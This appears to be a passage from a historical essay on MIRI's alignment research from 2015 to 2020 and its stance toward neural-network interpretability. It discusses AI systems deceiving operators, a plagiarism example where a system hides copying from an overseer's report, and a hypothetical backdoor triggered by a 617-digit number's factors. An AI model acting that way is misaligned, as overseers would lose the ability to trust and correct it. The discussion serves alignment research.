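In response, Cannell proposed testing AIs in simulated worlds rich enough to offer those options, without letting them find out that they had creators. Manfred thought this would work for self-driving cars but not for a very intelligent system, which would learn how reality differs from the simulation and might then behave quite differently. This is the same problem as with the evolved circuit, since a simulation contains only what somebody thought to include.

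Another objection, developed by Kaj Sotala, was that the assumption of unlimited computing power is itself misleading. The diamond puzzle is about what happens when the machine finds that its one true model of the world contains no carbon atoms. A real machine, with limited power, would instead keep several models, using the coarse ones most of the time and switching to a finer one when the extra precision was worth the effort. The problem would then be to keep "carbon atom" in one model linked to the right pattern of particles in another. Sotala expected anyone building general AI to have to solve this anyway, probably by experiment. If so, ordinary AI research would solve the problem MIRI had chosen.

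Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build general AI, and asking the programmer how the system models the world. Soares strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm. He asked whether Cannell thought the programmer would instead say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell said that the system would consist largely of neural networks, but that the programmer would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing".

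Eleven years later, the developers of large models would mostly have to give the answer about the big neural net. Cannell was right about neural networks but too hopeful about how well people would understand them. Soares was wrong about how capable AI would arrive, but he and Fallenstein had acknowledged in the agenda that systems made of "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence for reasons nobody quite understood. They wrote that people would then be unlikely to succeed in aligning those systems.

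### Do the concepts have to come first?

The two coin-watching learners can also support the opposite conclusion from the one Soares drew. An engineer who has never heard of priors could run both learners for thirty flips, see that B succeeds and A doesn't, and compare their insides. The only difference is that A has a 0 where B has a 0.000001. If the engineer changes the 0 and runs A again, A learns the pattern, and the engineer has discovered why zeros matter just by looking and tinkering.

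Soares's argument doesn't rule this out. But the engineer needed to see a failure first, which is fine for coin flips and much less so for a system that could do irreparable damage. Cannell would reply that people can produce the failure in a small system where it does no harm. The disagreement therefore depends on whether what people learn from weak systems remains true of powerful ones. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that it would without a theory to explain why. Cannell thought nobody could develop a good theory without a lot of experimental data.

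The small network that learned clock arithmetic gives some support to each side. Researchers discovered its unexpected method by examining it, but they recognised the Fourier transforms in it only because mathematicians had already invented them. They would have had a harder time with a network that relied on mathematics nobody knew.

Trained networks also lack the labelled list of priors that makes the coin example easy. What a network can and can't learn depends on its architecture, its training data and the way gradient descent works. A researcher who knows exactly what a dangerous prior is would still have to find out whether a particular network has anything like one. Soares's position in 2015 was that inspection is not sufficient without theory, but his own example suggests that researchers need inspection just as much as theory, at least for neural networks.

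### Who was supposed to study the networks

The agenda discusses machine learning in general, but it doesn't discuss interpretability or mention neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody could write a rule for recognising cats by hand, although a machine can learn one, and they suggest that machines might learn human values in a similar way. They worry, much as Yudkowsky did about smiles, that a machine trained on examples of happy people might build animatronics that imitate happiness. To address this, they propose a system that notices which questions its training examples leave open and asks its operators about them, but they don't propose that the operators look inside the system.

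A topic's absence from the agenda is no evidence that Soares and Fallenstein thought it unimportant, because they chose topics on other grounds too. They wanted problems that were tractable, so that work could start at once, and uncrowded, so that the work wouldn't happen anyway. They also wanted problems that were focused, meaning useful for making AI safe rather than just more capable, and that people couldn't safely delegate to machines. A machine might well improve its own eyesight, but one with reasons to deceive its makers couldn't be trusted to design the protections against deception. Soares and Fallenstein describe program verification as "absolutely crucial" but leave it out, mainly because an active community was already working on it.

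They don't say whether they left out interpretability for the same reason, but Soares's remarks the next year suggest that they did. In *MIRI's Approach* he wrote that many AI researchers were already building "transparency tools for neural networks". When someone asked in June 2015 who else was doing Friendly AI research, he replied that it depended on what counted. He said that work on making machine learning more transparent, among other things, might count, and he expected new grants to bring in many people doing long-term safety research. But he knew of nobody outside MIRI working on the theory of highly reliable agents.

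Researchers who worked more closely with neural networks thought that transparency was getting too little attention. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), a record of discussions that March and April, describes work on transparency and a few similar goals as "fairly limited" compared with work on accuracy. The three wanted the field to give problems such as transparent AI enough attention. Olah had visualized what happens inside very small networks and had then developed techniques for larger ones at Google. This doesn't quite contradict Soares, since a field that is tiny by the standards of machine learning can still look crowded to an institute with three researchers. But it suggests that a preference for uncrowded fields would have been a poor reason to ignore transparency.

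Soares didn't say whether people could understand trained networks well enough, or soon enough. He wrote as though others were gradually dealing with the problem, which suggests mild hope that it could be solved but is far from a forecast. In June, a questioner asked what would happen to MIRI's work if AI researchers succeeded by trial and error. Soares said he saw few other paths to a good outcome. He would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years that ended with "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

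That explains why he preferred the theory, but not what to do if the hacks succeeded first. MIRI took questions from the public the following year in *Ask MIRI Anything* (MIRI, 2016). By then, half of its research team had started on a separate machine learning agenda, and Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's work in a write-up that Soares called "quite critical".

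## 2016–2017: whether opaque learned systems could be aligned at all

The machine learning agenda was MIRI's plan in case advanced AI resembled deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who led it, decided around March 2016 that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. At about the same time, some of her colleagues began to expect advanced AI sooner. In August, MIRI (2016) told supporters that it would split its research time between the new agenda and the 2014 one.

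MIRI's researchers considered this a bad scenario. A reply to a reader's question under MIRI's autumn fundraising post called it "relatively pessimistic", because there might be little time left for safety research and the AI might be hardly more principled than the deep learning of 2016. A principled system here is one people build from a theory of reasoning they understand, while a messy one comes from training or some other search, as the switch networks did.

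### Eight problems

Taylor made three assumptions in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk. She assumed that future systems would probably still rely on something like deep learning, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it would be a good idea to give it limited tasks, such as building a million houses, rather than have it work out what people value and act on that. She wasn't confident that all three were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

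In the agenda itself, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), ask how to train a system that will:

- notice when its training examples don't settle a new case, and ask a person
- imitate a person who is doing something difficult
- act in ways that an overseer can judge accurately
- pursue a goal in the world, such as food in a room, and not just a camera image of food
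- form cautious concepts, so that a request for a screwdriver doesn't produce a microscopic one
- avoid large side effects
- stop once it has achieved its goal well enough
- lack the usual incentives to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources

Most of these call for better training or better objectives, and could in principle succeed without anyone understanding the resulting network. For example, one existing approach to the first problem is "knows what it knows" learning. Suppose a learner is considering the rules "at least one is on", "exactly one is on" and "both are on" for the two light switches. It answers only when every rule that still fits the evidence gives the same answer, and otherwise it asks.

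With both switches off, all three rules give "no", so the learner answers "no". With only *a* on, the rules disagree, so it asks, is told "yes", and discards "both are on". With only *b* on, the two remaining rules agree, so it answers "yes". With both on, they disagree, so it asks again, and the answer leaves only the right rule. The learner has asked two questions and made no mistakes.

If the person actually meant "*a* is on", which isn't one of the three rules, the learner again gets the answer "yes" when only *a* is on. When only *b* is on, its two remaining rules both give "yes", so it answers "yes" without asking and is wrong. The guarantee is far from covering a neural network in the real world because, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, it holds only if the learner's hypotheses include a correct one, and efficient versions exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

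### Judging the work without seeing how it was done

Informed oversight, the third item on the list, starts from a simple way to train a system for a task that nobody can define, such as writing a good novel. A person who can recognise a good novel rates each attempt, and training adjusts the system to earn higher ratings.

This fails if the overseer can't judge the work from the finished product. Taylor and colleagues use the example of plagiarism. Copying and rewording a novel is much easier than finding the original among all the books ever published, so an overseer can be far more intelligent than the system and still miss the copying. Suppose the overseer would give the system's own best novel 6 out of 10, a disguised copy 9, and a copy they recognise 0. If they recognise one copy in ten, copying scores 8.1 on average, so training will favour it.

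Paul Christiano, a frequent collaborator of MIRI's who was then at OpenAI, had suggested training the system to produce a report with each piece of work. For a novel, the report might list the books the novel draws on. If the system lists them honestly, copying earns 0 and original work earns 6, so training now favours original work.

But a system rewarded only for high ratings would do better to leave the copied book off the list. Training therefore has to reward an informative report even when it lowers the novel's rating. It isn't clear how to score that, because an overseer who can't find the original can't tell that it is missing from the list. The designers also have to decide what a report can contain, and a list of books would not help the overseer detect a kind of misbehaviour that the designers never thought of.

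Taylor and colleagues discuss transparency as a way to help the overseer. Someone who can see why a system made a decision can judge its reasons as well as the result. They call neural networks powerful but opaque, and cite some preliminary techniques for visualising what the networks represent. They also cite methods that work out which inputs mattered to a system using only its inputs and outputs.

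Such methods can miss an input that affects a network's decisions, as the bank's mortgage network shows. It rejects an applicant from a poor district who has a job but no savings, but would approve the same person from another district. Changing only the district therefore reveals that the address matters. If an applicant has both a job and savings, changing the district doesn't change the decision, and someone running the same test could conclude that the network ignores addresses. Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear whether methods of this kind would work on highly capable systems. They also mention systems designed to be transparent, such as those that make medical predictions using a list of rules short enough for a person to read in full.

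They conclude that more transparent systems would be "a good first step" toward oversight, but that nobody had yet dealt with a system that could manipulate or get around its supervisors. Researchers didn't know what sort of guarantee would justify confidence in an overseer's judgement. So by 2016 Yudkowsky had co-authored an agenda that treats looking inside networks as useful, though as one aid to a person supervising training and not as one of the eight problems.

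### Why the work stalled

By October 2017 Taylor had stopped working on the agenda. In a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the initials come from the paper's title), she said the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Researchers in agent theory had made more progress on problems such as logical uncertainty (the puzzle about the unknown digit of π), which they had chosen because they felt strongly that a solution had to exist.

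The problems also didn't suit people who, like Taylor, preferred theory to experiments. For the goal of putting food in a room, it wasn't clear that anyone could state the problem mathematically. Taylor was officially in charge but mostly worked on other things, including *Logical Induction*, and she admitted that this had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still describes the problems as highly important, but says MIRI reduced its focus on them because they had proved less obviously tractable than its other work. The timing is odd because, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think that general AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected. That should have made the agenda's scenario more probable, since something else would have less time to replace deep learning. Later that year, MIRI (2017)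 announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent theory.

Taylor doesn't mention any attempt to look inside a network, so the agenda's failure is little evidence about whether that would have worked. The failure does show how hard it was to make progress on learned systems with MIRI's usual methods.

### A puzzle inside a black box

In January 2017 Taylor published her understanding of a long-running dispute about the kind of AI that safety researchers should try to align. Christiano favoured messy AI, the kind that gradient descent finds. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein favoured developing principled AI. Taylor called their position the "MIRI" view, in quotation marks because others at MIRI disagreed with it.

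Both sides thought that a search could produce a highly intelligent agent with worthless goals, that such an agent would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one fault would usually lead to another.

The argument for principled AI starts from the observation that people confused by a question that looks hopelessly messy can sometimes find a simple procedure behind it. Taylor's example is minimax, the rule of choosing a chess move on the assumption that each side will play its best move. Someone could have discovered it by noticing what a player thinks about during a game. People who build a system on such a procedure can explain why it does what it does. Soares and the others thought it would be strange to feel sure that a system built without one is aligned. Taylor had checked with Soares that this argument was close to some of his main intuitions.

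They also thought that mainstream AI research tends to hide confusion instead of removing it. Taylor's example is a neural network trained to predict mathematics. Even if it sensibly gives a 10% probability that an unknown digit of π is a 7, its makers still can't explain what makes that answer sensible. Their confusion about logical uncertainty remains, hidden in the black box of "what this neural net learns to do".

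This matters most where nobody can check the answers. Taylor separated problems where people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work from problems where they couldn't. The first kind includes finding a digit of π, which a computer can check, and the second includes predicting whether a plan will turn out well over a century. Simple rules of reasoning can carry over from the first kind to the second, as when scientists make predictions about distant galaxies. A blind search might find an agent that uses such rules, but the agent could have aims of its own. Christiano mostly agreed and thought theory was the right way to approach the problem. Taylor considered that a great deal of progress in the dispute.

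Another possible response to the mathematics example is to study how the network arrives at 10%. If researchers worked that out, they would have a candidate for the missing principle without having to find it by reflection. Taylor's list of intuitions for each side doesn't include this response. It might not be enough, because the network's method could be a collection of unrelated tricks, or could fail on claims that nobody had tested. To judge the method, researchers would need a standard of good reasoning, such as the market test in *Logical Induction*, so there is a case for both developing the theory and examining networks.

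### Christiano's alternative

Christiano argued that safety researchers, as a small part of the AI field, were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. He wanted them to take whatever works and look for an equally powerful version that does what people want. For example, if a system works because gradient descent finds parameters that score well on a test of competence, researchers would try to use gradient descent to find parameters that score well on both competence and alignment.

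Nobody had shown that aligning opaque learned systems was impossible. Christiano expected the search for a method to end either in success or in a clear reason why no method exists, which would help persuade people that they had to coordinate to keep unsafe AI from winning out. He also doubted that good reasoning has a tidy core. It might be as messy as biology, and the success of deep learning suggested that it is better for machines to learn good rules of reasoning than for people to write them.

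His plan needed people to supervise systems that work much faster than they do. A person who takes 24 hours to check a decision can keep up with a system that makes one every second if the system can recognise unfamiliar cases, as the switch learner does, and refers only one decision in 86,400 to the person. With help from other AI systems in checking, the person can also oversee a more capable system than they could alone. Taylor called "knows what it knows" learning a clean but impractical demonstration of the idea.

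Christiano also thought an AI could help people with their everyday aims without a finished theory of decisions, since people manage without one. Taylor found this important. She suspected the senior researchers were wary because the idea was vague and the old puzzles might return as soon as anyone tried to make it precise.

Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach and pessimistic about the alternatives. She thought that if his approach failed, it would probably be because it had to work for whatever powerful AI other people built, whereas the principled approach needs only one good design. Wei Dai, commenting on her post, was more pessimistic than either side. He argued that an aligned system has extra parts to design, maintain and protect, so an unaligned one would probably be cheaper and quicker to build.

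### What outsiders thought of the theory

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's agent theory was harsher than anything in Taylor's account. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous year and a half. Eight outside academics reviewed them, as did four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the visualisation researcher Chris Olah. Open Philanthropy thought the work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

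The advisors strongly agreed that the theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It didn't thoroughly review MIRI's machine learning agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on it, but mentioned the agenda as one reason MIRI's research might improve.

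The review doesn't name a replacement for agent theory. One internal reviewer comes closer to naming one in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviewer expected that people would have to build systems "trained to reason well", and that the reliability of those systems would be an empirical question. The reviewer also thought people could legitimately disagree, and that anyone who considered the case clear-cut probably hadn't engaged with MIRI's argument.

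Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, largely accepted this forecast. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard alignment would be without a strong principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, not about how likely people were to have that understanding by default. He was also more hopeful than the reviewers that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first.

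The advisors were right about deep learning, but that didn't refute Soares, because he wasn't counting on advanced AI turning out to be principled. But his plan did need the theory to influence what AI developers built, and the review was evidence that the theory wasn't impressing them.

Another reviewer argued that even if logical self-reference causes trouble for machines that prove theorems, real systems would rely on rules of thumb. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something unworkable. That is a fair answer only if the rule of thumb does approximate the ideal, and a network could instead have learned something with quite different faults.

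A critic commenting on the fundraising post found the review so worrying that he bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next assessment wouldn't be more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

### Dewey's estimates

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review. In 2017 Dewey published a fuller assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the core of agent theory, and estimated about a 25% chance that this work would apply to advanced AI.

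Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete theory of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but Dewey could report only that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring. A theory might also describe a network correctly without being useful. Someone might show that a network which predicts its next input approximates an ideal reasoner, yet not know how the network works or when it will fail. The two switch networks are a small example. Both fit the description "exactly one is on", but one can't tell from it how differently they treat dimmers.

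The theory's lack of supporters among AI researchers brought Dewey's estimate down to about 20%. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was good work that had gone unappreciated, since few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a handful of philosophers had studied it seriously and convinced Dewey that it was good, and Dewey knew of no comparable endorsement for the rest of the theory.

Dewey lowered the figure to about 10% after considering the alternatives. Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, especially on "learning to reason from humans", was more promising. Training usually rewards results without constraining how the system reaches them. Dewey, drawing on Christiano, wanted to train systems to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, so that a system could reach a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

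Christiano argued that the system wouldn't have to imitate human judgement perfectly. He compared good behaviour to a crater with the right answer at the bottom. A system that starts anywhere inside would do things like consult the user and avoid manipulating them, and these habits would gradually bring it closer to the right answer.

The proposal assumes that the steps people approve are the ones that produce the decision. That depends on what happens inside the system, and Dewey's argument doesn't discuss how anyone would find out. Dewey conceded that very little work existed on aligning systems through learned rules of reasoning, and that parts of agent theory might be necessary. If they were, Dewey expected failures in weaker systems to reveal this in time, unless the failures appeared only in powerful systems.

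Soares called Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasoning decent, but disagreed about which failures to worry about. He thought a team was more likely to get stuck, or to see clearly that its system was misaligned and have no way to fix it in a reasonable time, than to go straight from one flaw to catastrophe. He compared the problem to the early-1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. The decision looked small, but decades later it was still a major source of security holes. Soares feared that AI developers who lacked the theory would make similar choices by guesswork.

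He also thought AIXI was a poor test because it combines ideas the field already had. Probability theory was a better example, since researchers use it to justify and analyse machine learning methods. That shows theory can be useful in AI, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theory would be.

### Learning and oversight as the rival

In these exchanges, the alternative to agent theory combined learning with human oversight. Christiano and Dewey wanted people to train systems on human judgement, check a sample of the results, and use AI to help with the checking. Taylor and colleagues recognised that interpretability could improve the checking, but nobody proposed it as the main route to alignment. Olah was one of the advisors, but the published reviews are anonymous, so his role isn't evidence that anyone did.

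Nobody in the dispute thought it was safe to run a powerful system without good reason to trust it. Dewey wrote that people should be very worried unless they could describe what an advanced AI was doing in a way that made them confident in it. He thought that description might come from how the system was trained, while Soares wanted an account of how it reasons.

On feasibility, Soares and the reviewer had agreed only about what would happen by default. Neither estimated how much people could understand by examining the internals of trained networks, and the preliminary techniques that Taylor and colleagues cite gave them little basis for an estimate.

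Soares came closest to addressing whether understanding a network would be enough in a footnote to MIRI's fundraising post. To use a highly capable system safely, he expected people to need "a good model of how the system does its cognitive labor", and of how that work serves the intended goal. He didn't say that the model has to come from agent theory, so the footnote alone would allow someone to get it by reverse-engineering a trained network. But in the same post he wrote that alignable designs are a small subset of all possible smarter-than-human systems, and that MIRI wanted AI developers to have more understandable designs to choose from than those of 2016. If that is right, even a perfect explanation of a badly designed network might only show that it can't be aligned.

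MIRI gave a similar answer when it took questions from the public that October (MIRI 2016). In one reply, it said the main difficulty is working out what properties an aligned system should have, more than verifying that a system has them. Interpretability helps mostly with verification, so on this view it leaves the larger part of the problem unsolved. Christiano would have disagreed that people need to specify those properties in advance, since he hoped systems could learn enough of them from human feedback.

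MIRI also continued to prefer neglected work. One reviewer had held up a different sort of research as a model, in which researchers found that a popular learning algorithm systematically overestimated how well things would go, corrected it, and improved its performance. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus efforts, but thought the machine learning community could do it without MIRI. Taylor faced the same reasoning when someone asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning at all. She answered that the problems she was working on were still quite neglected, and that she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how to train learning systems through feedback.

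The neglect of agent theory gave funders a reason to support it, even at Dewey's 10%. Dewey wanted someone to keep working on it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth. In his answers to Dewey and the reviewers, Soares defended MIRI's research and didn't ask anyone to fund work on the insides of neural networks. This is relevant to a later claim that MIRI had recommended such funding.

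## 2018: the attempt to replace gradient descent with something transparent

The research directions MIRI announced in 2017 were more ambitious than its machine learning agenda. Taylor and colleagues had asked how to train a network safely, whereas the new programme looked for a replacement for gradient descent. Soares (2018) explained the programme that November in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several MIRI staff helped to write and that he endorsed. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner about three years earlier.

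MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". It also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could inspect, and to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. Its work on agent theory continued. Soares regarded the new work as another approach to the same problem, and thought that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this either.

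### Deconfusion

"Deconfusion" connected the two. This is Soares's word for making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At age ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0.

In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor cleared this up by defining two infinite collections as the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Adding eight new items to the list 1, 2, 3, ... doesn't change its size, because you can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Subtraction goes wrong because taking infinitely many numbers away from the list can leave none, eight or infinitely many, depending on which ones you take. Soares understood this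 at twenty without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can pass deconfusion on.

Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Deep Blue reasons only about chess, so nobody needs to worry that it would take over the world on a much bigger computer. Some of the danger seems to start when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say what that means. It can't mean that the system considers the exact truth about the universe, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing any physics. Perhaps the system has to contain a small model of reality, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't.

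Someone who inspects a network to check whether it reasons about the real world would face the same question. But Soares's historical examples don't settle how to answer it. He admired James Clerk Maxwell for condensing hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism into a few equations. Maxwell could do that because Faraday had spent years experimenting on things he couldn't yet explain, which is also what interpretability researchers do.

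### Programs with types

Soares disclosed little about the technical work. MIRI's researchers used "high-level theoretical abstractions" to reason about the systems they built, wrote much of their code in Haskell, and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

A Haskell program consists of functions that turn inputs into outputs. Each function has a type, which states what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out, and the computer rejects a program whose parts don't fit together. Suppose a function takes a list of items of any kind and returns a list of items of the same kind. Without reading the function, a programmer can tell from its type that, given a list of names, it might reverse them, drop some or repeat some, but it can't return a name that wasn't on the list. The function has to work equally well on numbers or pictures, so it has no way to make up a name.

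More elaborate types can specify more about a function, for example that its output is always the input sorted. The computer then accepts the function only if the programmer supplies a proof that it does this. Shlegeris advised people who hoped to join MIRI to learn some of this "dependent" type theory, and Soares told recruits to expect clear feedback of the form "did my code type-check?"

Rewriting a neural network in Haskell would not be enough to make it transparent. Both switch networks have the type "two numbers in, one number out", which doesn't help predict what they do with dimmers. Types would be much more useful if people could divide reasoning itself into parts with known meanings, such as one that holds beliefs and another that compares plans. MIRI was looking for parts like that. Soares wanted to find them without returning to hand-coded symbolic AI, the tradition of expert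 systems, and without ignoring processing in which no single number stands for anything. He didn't give an example of such a part.

The new foundations had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but they didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use. Soares warned that they wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that for now people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract argument. The warning was candid, but relying on abstract argument left MIRI with few ways to find out early if the programme was failing.

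### Assurance without speed

Soares used interval arithmetic to explain how a discovery could make AI safer without making it more powerful. Suppose someone uses a calculator that keeps only four digits to find the difference between the square roots of 1,001 and 1,000. An ordinary calculator rounds each result to the nearest value it can store. One that uses interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each result, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

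| | Ordinary arithmetic | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 1,001 | 31.64 | 31.63 to 31.64 |
| Square root of 1,000 | 31.62 | 31.62 to 31.63 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |

The true difference is about 0.0158, so the ordinary answer is more than a quarter too high, and the user gets no warning. The interval is too wide to be very useful, but it contains the true difference, and the user can see from its width that the calculator needs more digits. Interval arithmetic takes about twice as much work. Soares noted that discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the calculations that AI depends on.

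He hoped the programme would help with questions such as whether there is "a loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" inside an optimiser. A good answer might provide the same kind of safety check, guaranteeing that a system isn't searching harder than its makers intended.

But other discoveries might resemble probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself yet was central to developing machine learning. Soares didn't think anyone could reliably tell beforehand which kind of insight they were about to have. This was one reason MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed sessions, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

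Neither the 2018 post nor MIRI's account of how the programme ended contains a design, code or an experimental result from it, so the public knows the programme's aims and tools but not its content. Soares did mention that during this work he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem in the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI (2018) described his paper on the solution as forthcoming.

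### "Too opaque to align in practice"

Soares made his harshest judgement of neural networks while explaining why MIRI wasn't trying to make existing systems more robust. Even after major progress on robustness, he wrote, a general AI built on principles similar to those of 2018 "would still be too opaque to align in practice". He presented this as MIRI's "sense" and didn't argue for it directly.

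Soares comes closest to an argument when he compares gradient descent with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose aims differ from the ones it was trained on. MIRI researchers developed this worry about learned optimisers the following year. The comparison gives a good reason to want to see inside a trained system, but it doesn't show that people can't, since nobody was examining brains while evolution shaped them. To conclude that such systems are too opaque to align, Soares also needed to show that interpretability wouldn't progress far enough in time, and he doesn't discuss interpretability research at all. He therefore states clearly, and at least partly argues, that opacity is dangerous, but he only assumes that interpretability won't solve the problem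 in time.

Soares qualified this position in a footnote. He allowed that the easiest way to build AI that people can't align might be through the descendants of deep learning, and that "perhaps the same is true for alignable AGI". He also wrote that if general AI was already close, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning. He therefore thought people would need deconfusion whether or not anyone replaced gradient descent. His view on sufficiency was the same as in 2015, except that he now gave more weight to the possibility that the theory would have to be used on neural networks.

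When Shlegeris took questions from the public in November 2019, one person asked about the general motivation behind MIRI's research. Speaking for himself, he replied that ordinary machine learning would probably lead to systems that were "completely uninterpretable", and that transparency tools couldn't fix this. Elsewhere in the same session he was more hopeful. He listed four things that might together prevent a trained system from deceiving people:

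- limits on which training methods people use
- training that pushes the system to become more transparent
- tools for interpreting neural networks
- a search for questions that would make the system behave unacceptably

The stronger any of these is, the weaker the others can be. But Shlegeris thought the search couldn't prevent deception without very good interpretability. Suppose a system behaves well until someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. In 2019 nobody knew how to find factors that large, so no search could have found the input that makes the system misbehave. The system only has to multiply the two numbers it is shown and compare the result with the 617-digit number. Someone who understood its internals could find that comparison and ask what it was for.

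Shlegeris didn't reconcile these answers. He may have given the pessimistic one to explain why MIRI chose its approach, and the hopeful one as his own opinion. Either way, while MIRI was looking for an alternative to neural networks, one of its researchers said publicly that interpretability could be a necessary part of aligning them.

### Giving up on the programme

In 2018 Soares was optimistic that hiring more engineers would speed up the work, because it no longer depended on a rare kind of mathematician. That November, Shlegeris expected to hire about ten engineers within a year, but MIRI hired around five. Shlegeris said he had become pickier, since small differences in ability led to large differences in output. One reason was that the code used "crazy abstractions", which helped programmers who understood them and hindered those who didn't. This is a problem for transparency by design,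 because a system can be clear to the few people who built it but unclear to the engineers at an AI company who would have to adopt it.

The secrecy also had drawbacks. Shlegeris thought that by engaging less with critics, MIRI was probably raising the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but that the risk was worth taking. He also admitted that he had joined without a strong independent understanding of why MIRI's work made sense. Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer who joined in November 2018, explained on LessWrong that he mostly worked around the edges of MIRI's private projects, and that some of what he wanted to do needed more outside feedback than he could get working privately.

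In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the attempt to find practical new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since MIRI's annual spending had risen from about $3.5 million in 2018 to over $7.4 million, though part of that went on relocating staff during the pandemic.

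Outsiders have never seen the work, so they can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. The failure is therefore weak evidence that nobody can build a transparent alternative to gradient descent, but stronger evidence that nobody was going to build one quickly, since the people who believed in the idea most worked on it for about three years without finding enough to justify continuing.

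MIRI's leaders did not turn to interpretability after abandoning the programme. They remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected that whatever they tried next wouldn't look much like the research that was popular elsewhere. Some of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the failed work. Work on agent theory also continued, and MIRI picked out two pieces of it as the most interesting public work of the year. One was a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among your hypotheses, the situation Emmy faces in *Embedded Agency*. MIRI moved to public advocacy three years later.

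In the 2018 post, Soares still encouraged alignment work outside MIRI, recommending the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley as places to work. He also said that MIRI would fund original and promising alignment ideas, or help the people behind them find funding elsewhere, even if the ideas were unrelated to its own agenda. An interpretability researcher could have applied on those terms, but Soares didn't single out interpretability for funding.

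### Could anything else be easier to read?

MIRI's programme assumed that a system could be as generally useful as a trained network but much easier to understand. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a writer called 1a3orn argues that such a system probably can't exist. The title refers to the huge grids of numbers that make up a neural network.

1a3orn starts with the fact that every intelligent animal has a brain made of many simple, connected units. People spent decades writing specialised programs to recognise images or translate languages, and neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. Among systems of this general kind, today's networks are unusually easy to study. Their numbers are stored in a file and their calculations happen in a fixed order, whereas brain cells fire at different times and even the strength of the connection between two of them is hard to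 measure.

1a3orn mainly argues that the complexity comes from the world. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent more or less everything people write about. Any other system that predicted equally well would need to do the same, so it would also be very hard to understand at first. On this view, calling the numbers inscrutable is like deciding to study something other than Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions, which Johannes Kepler used to discover his laws.

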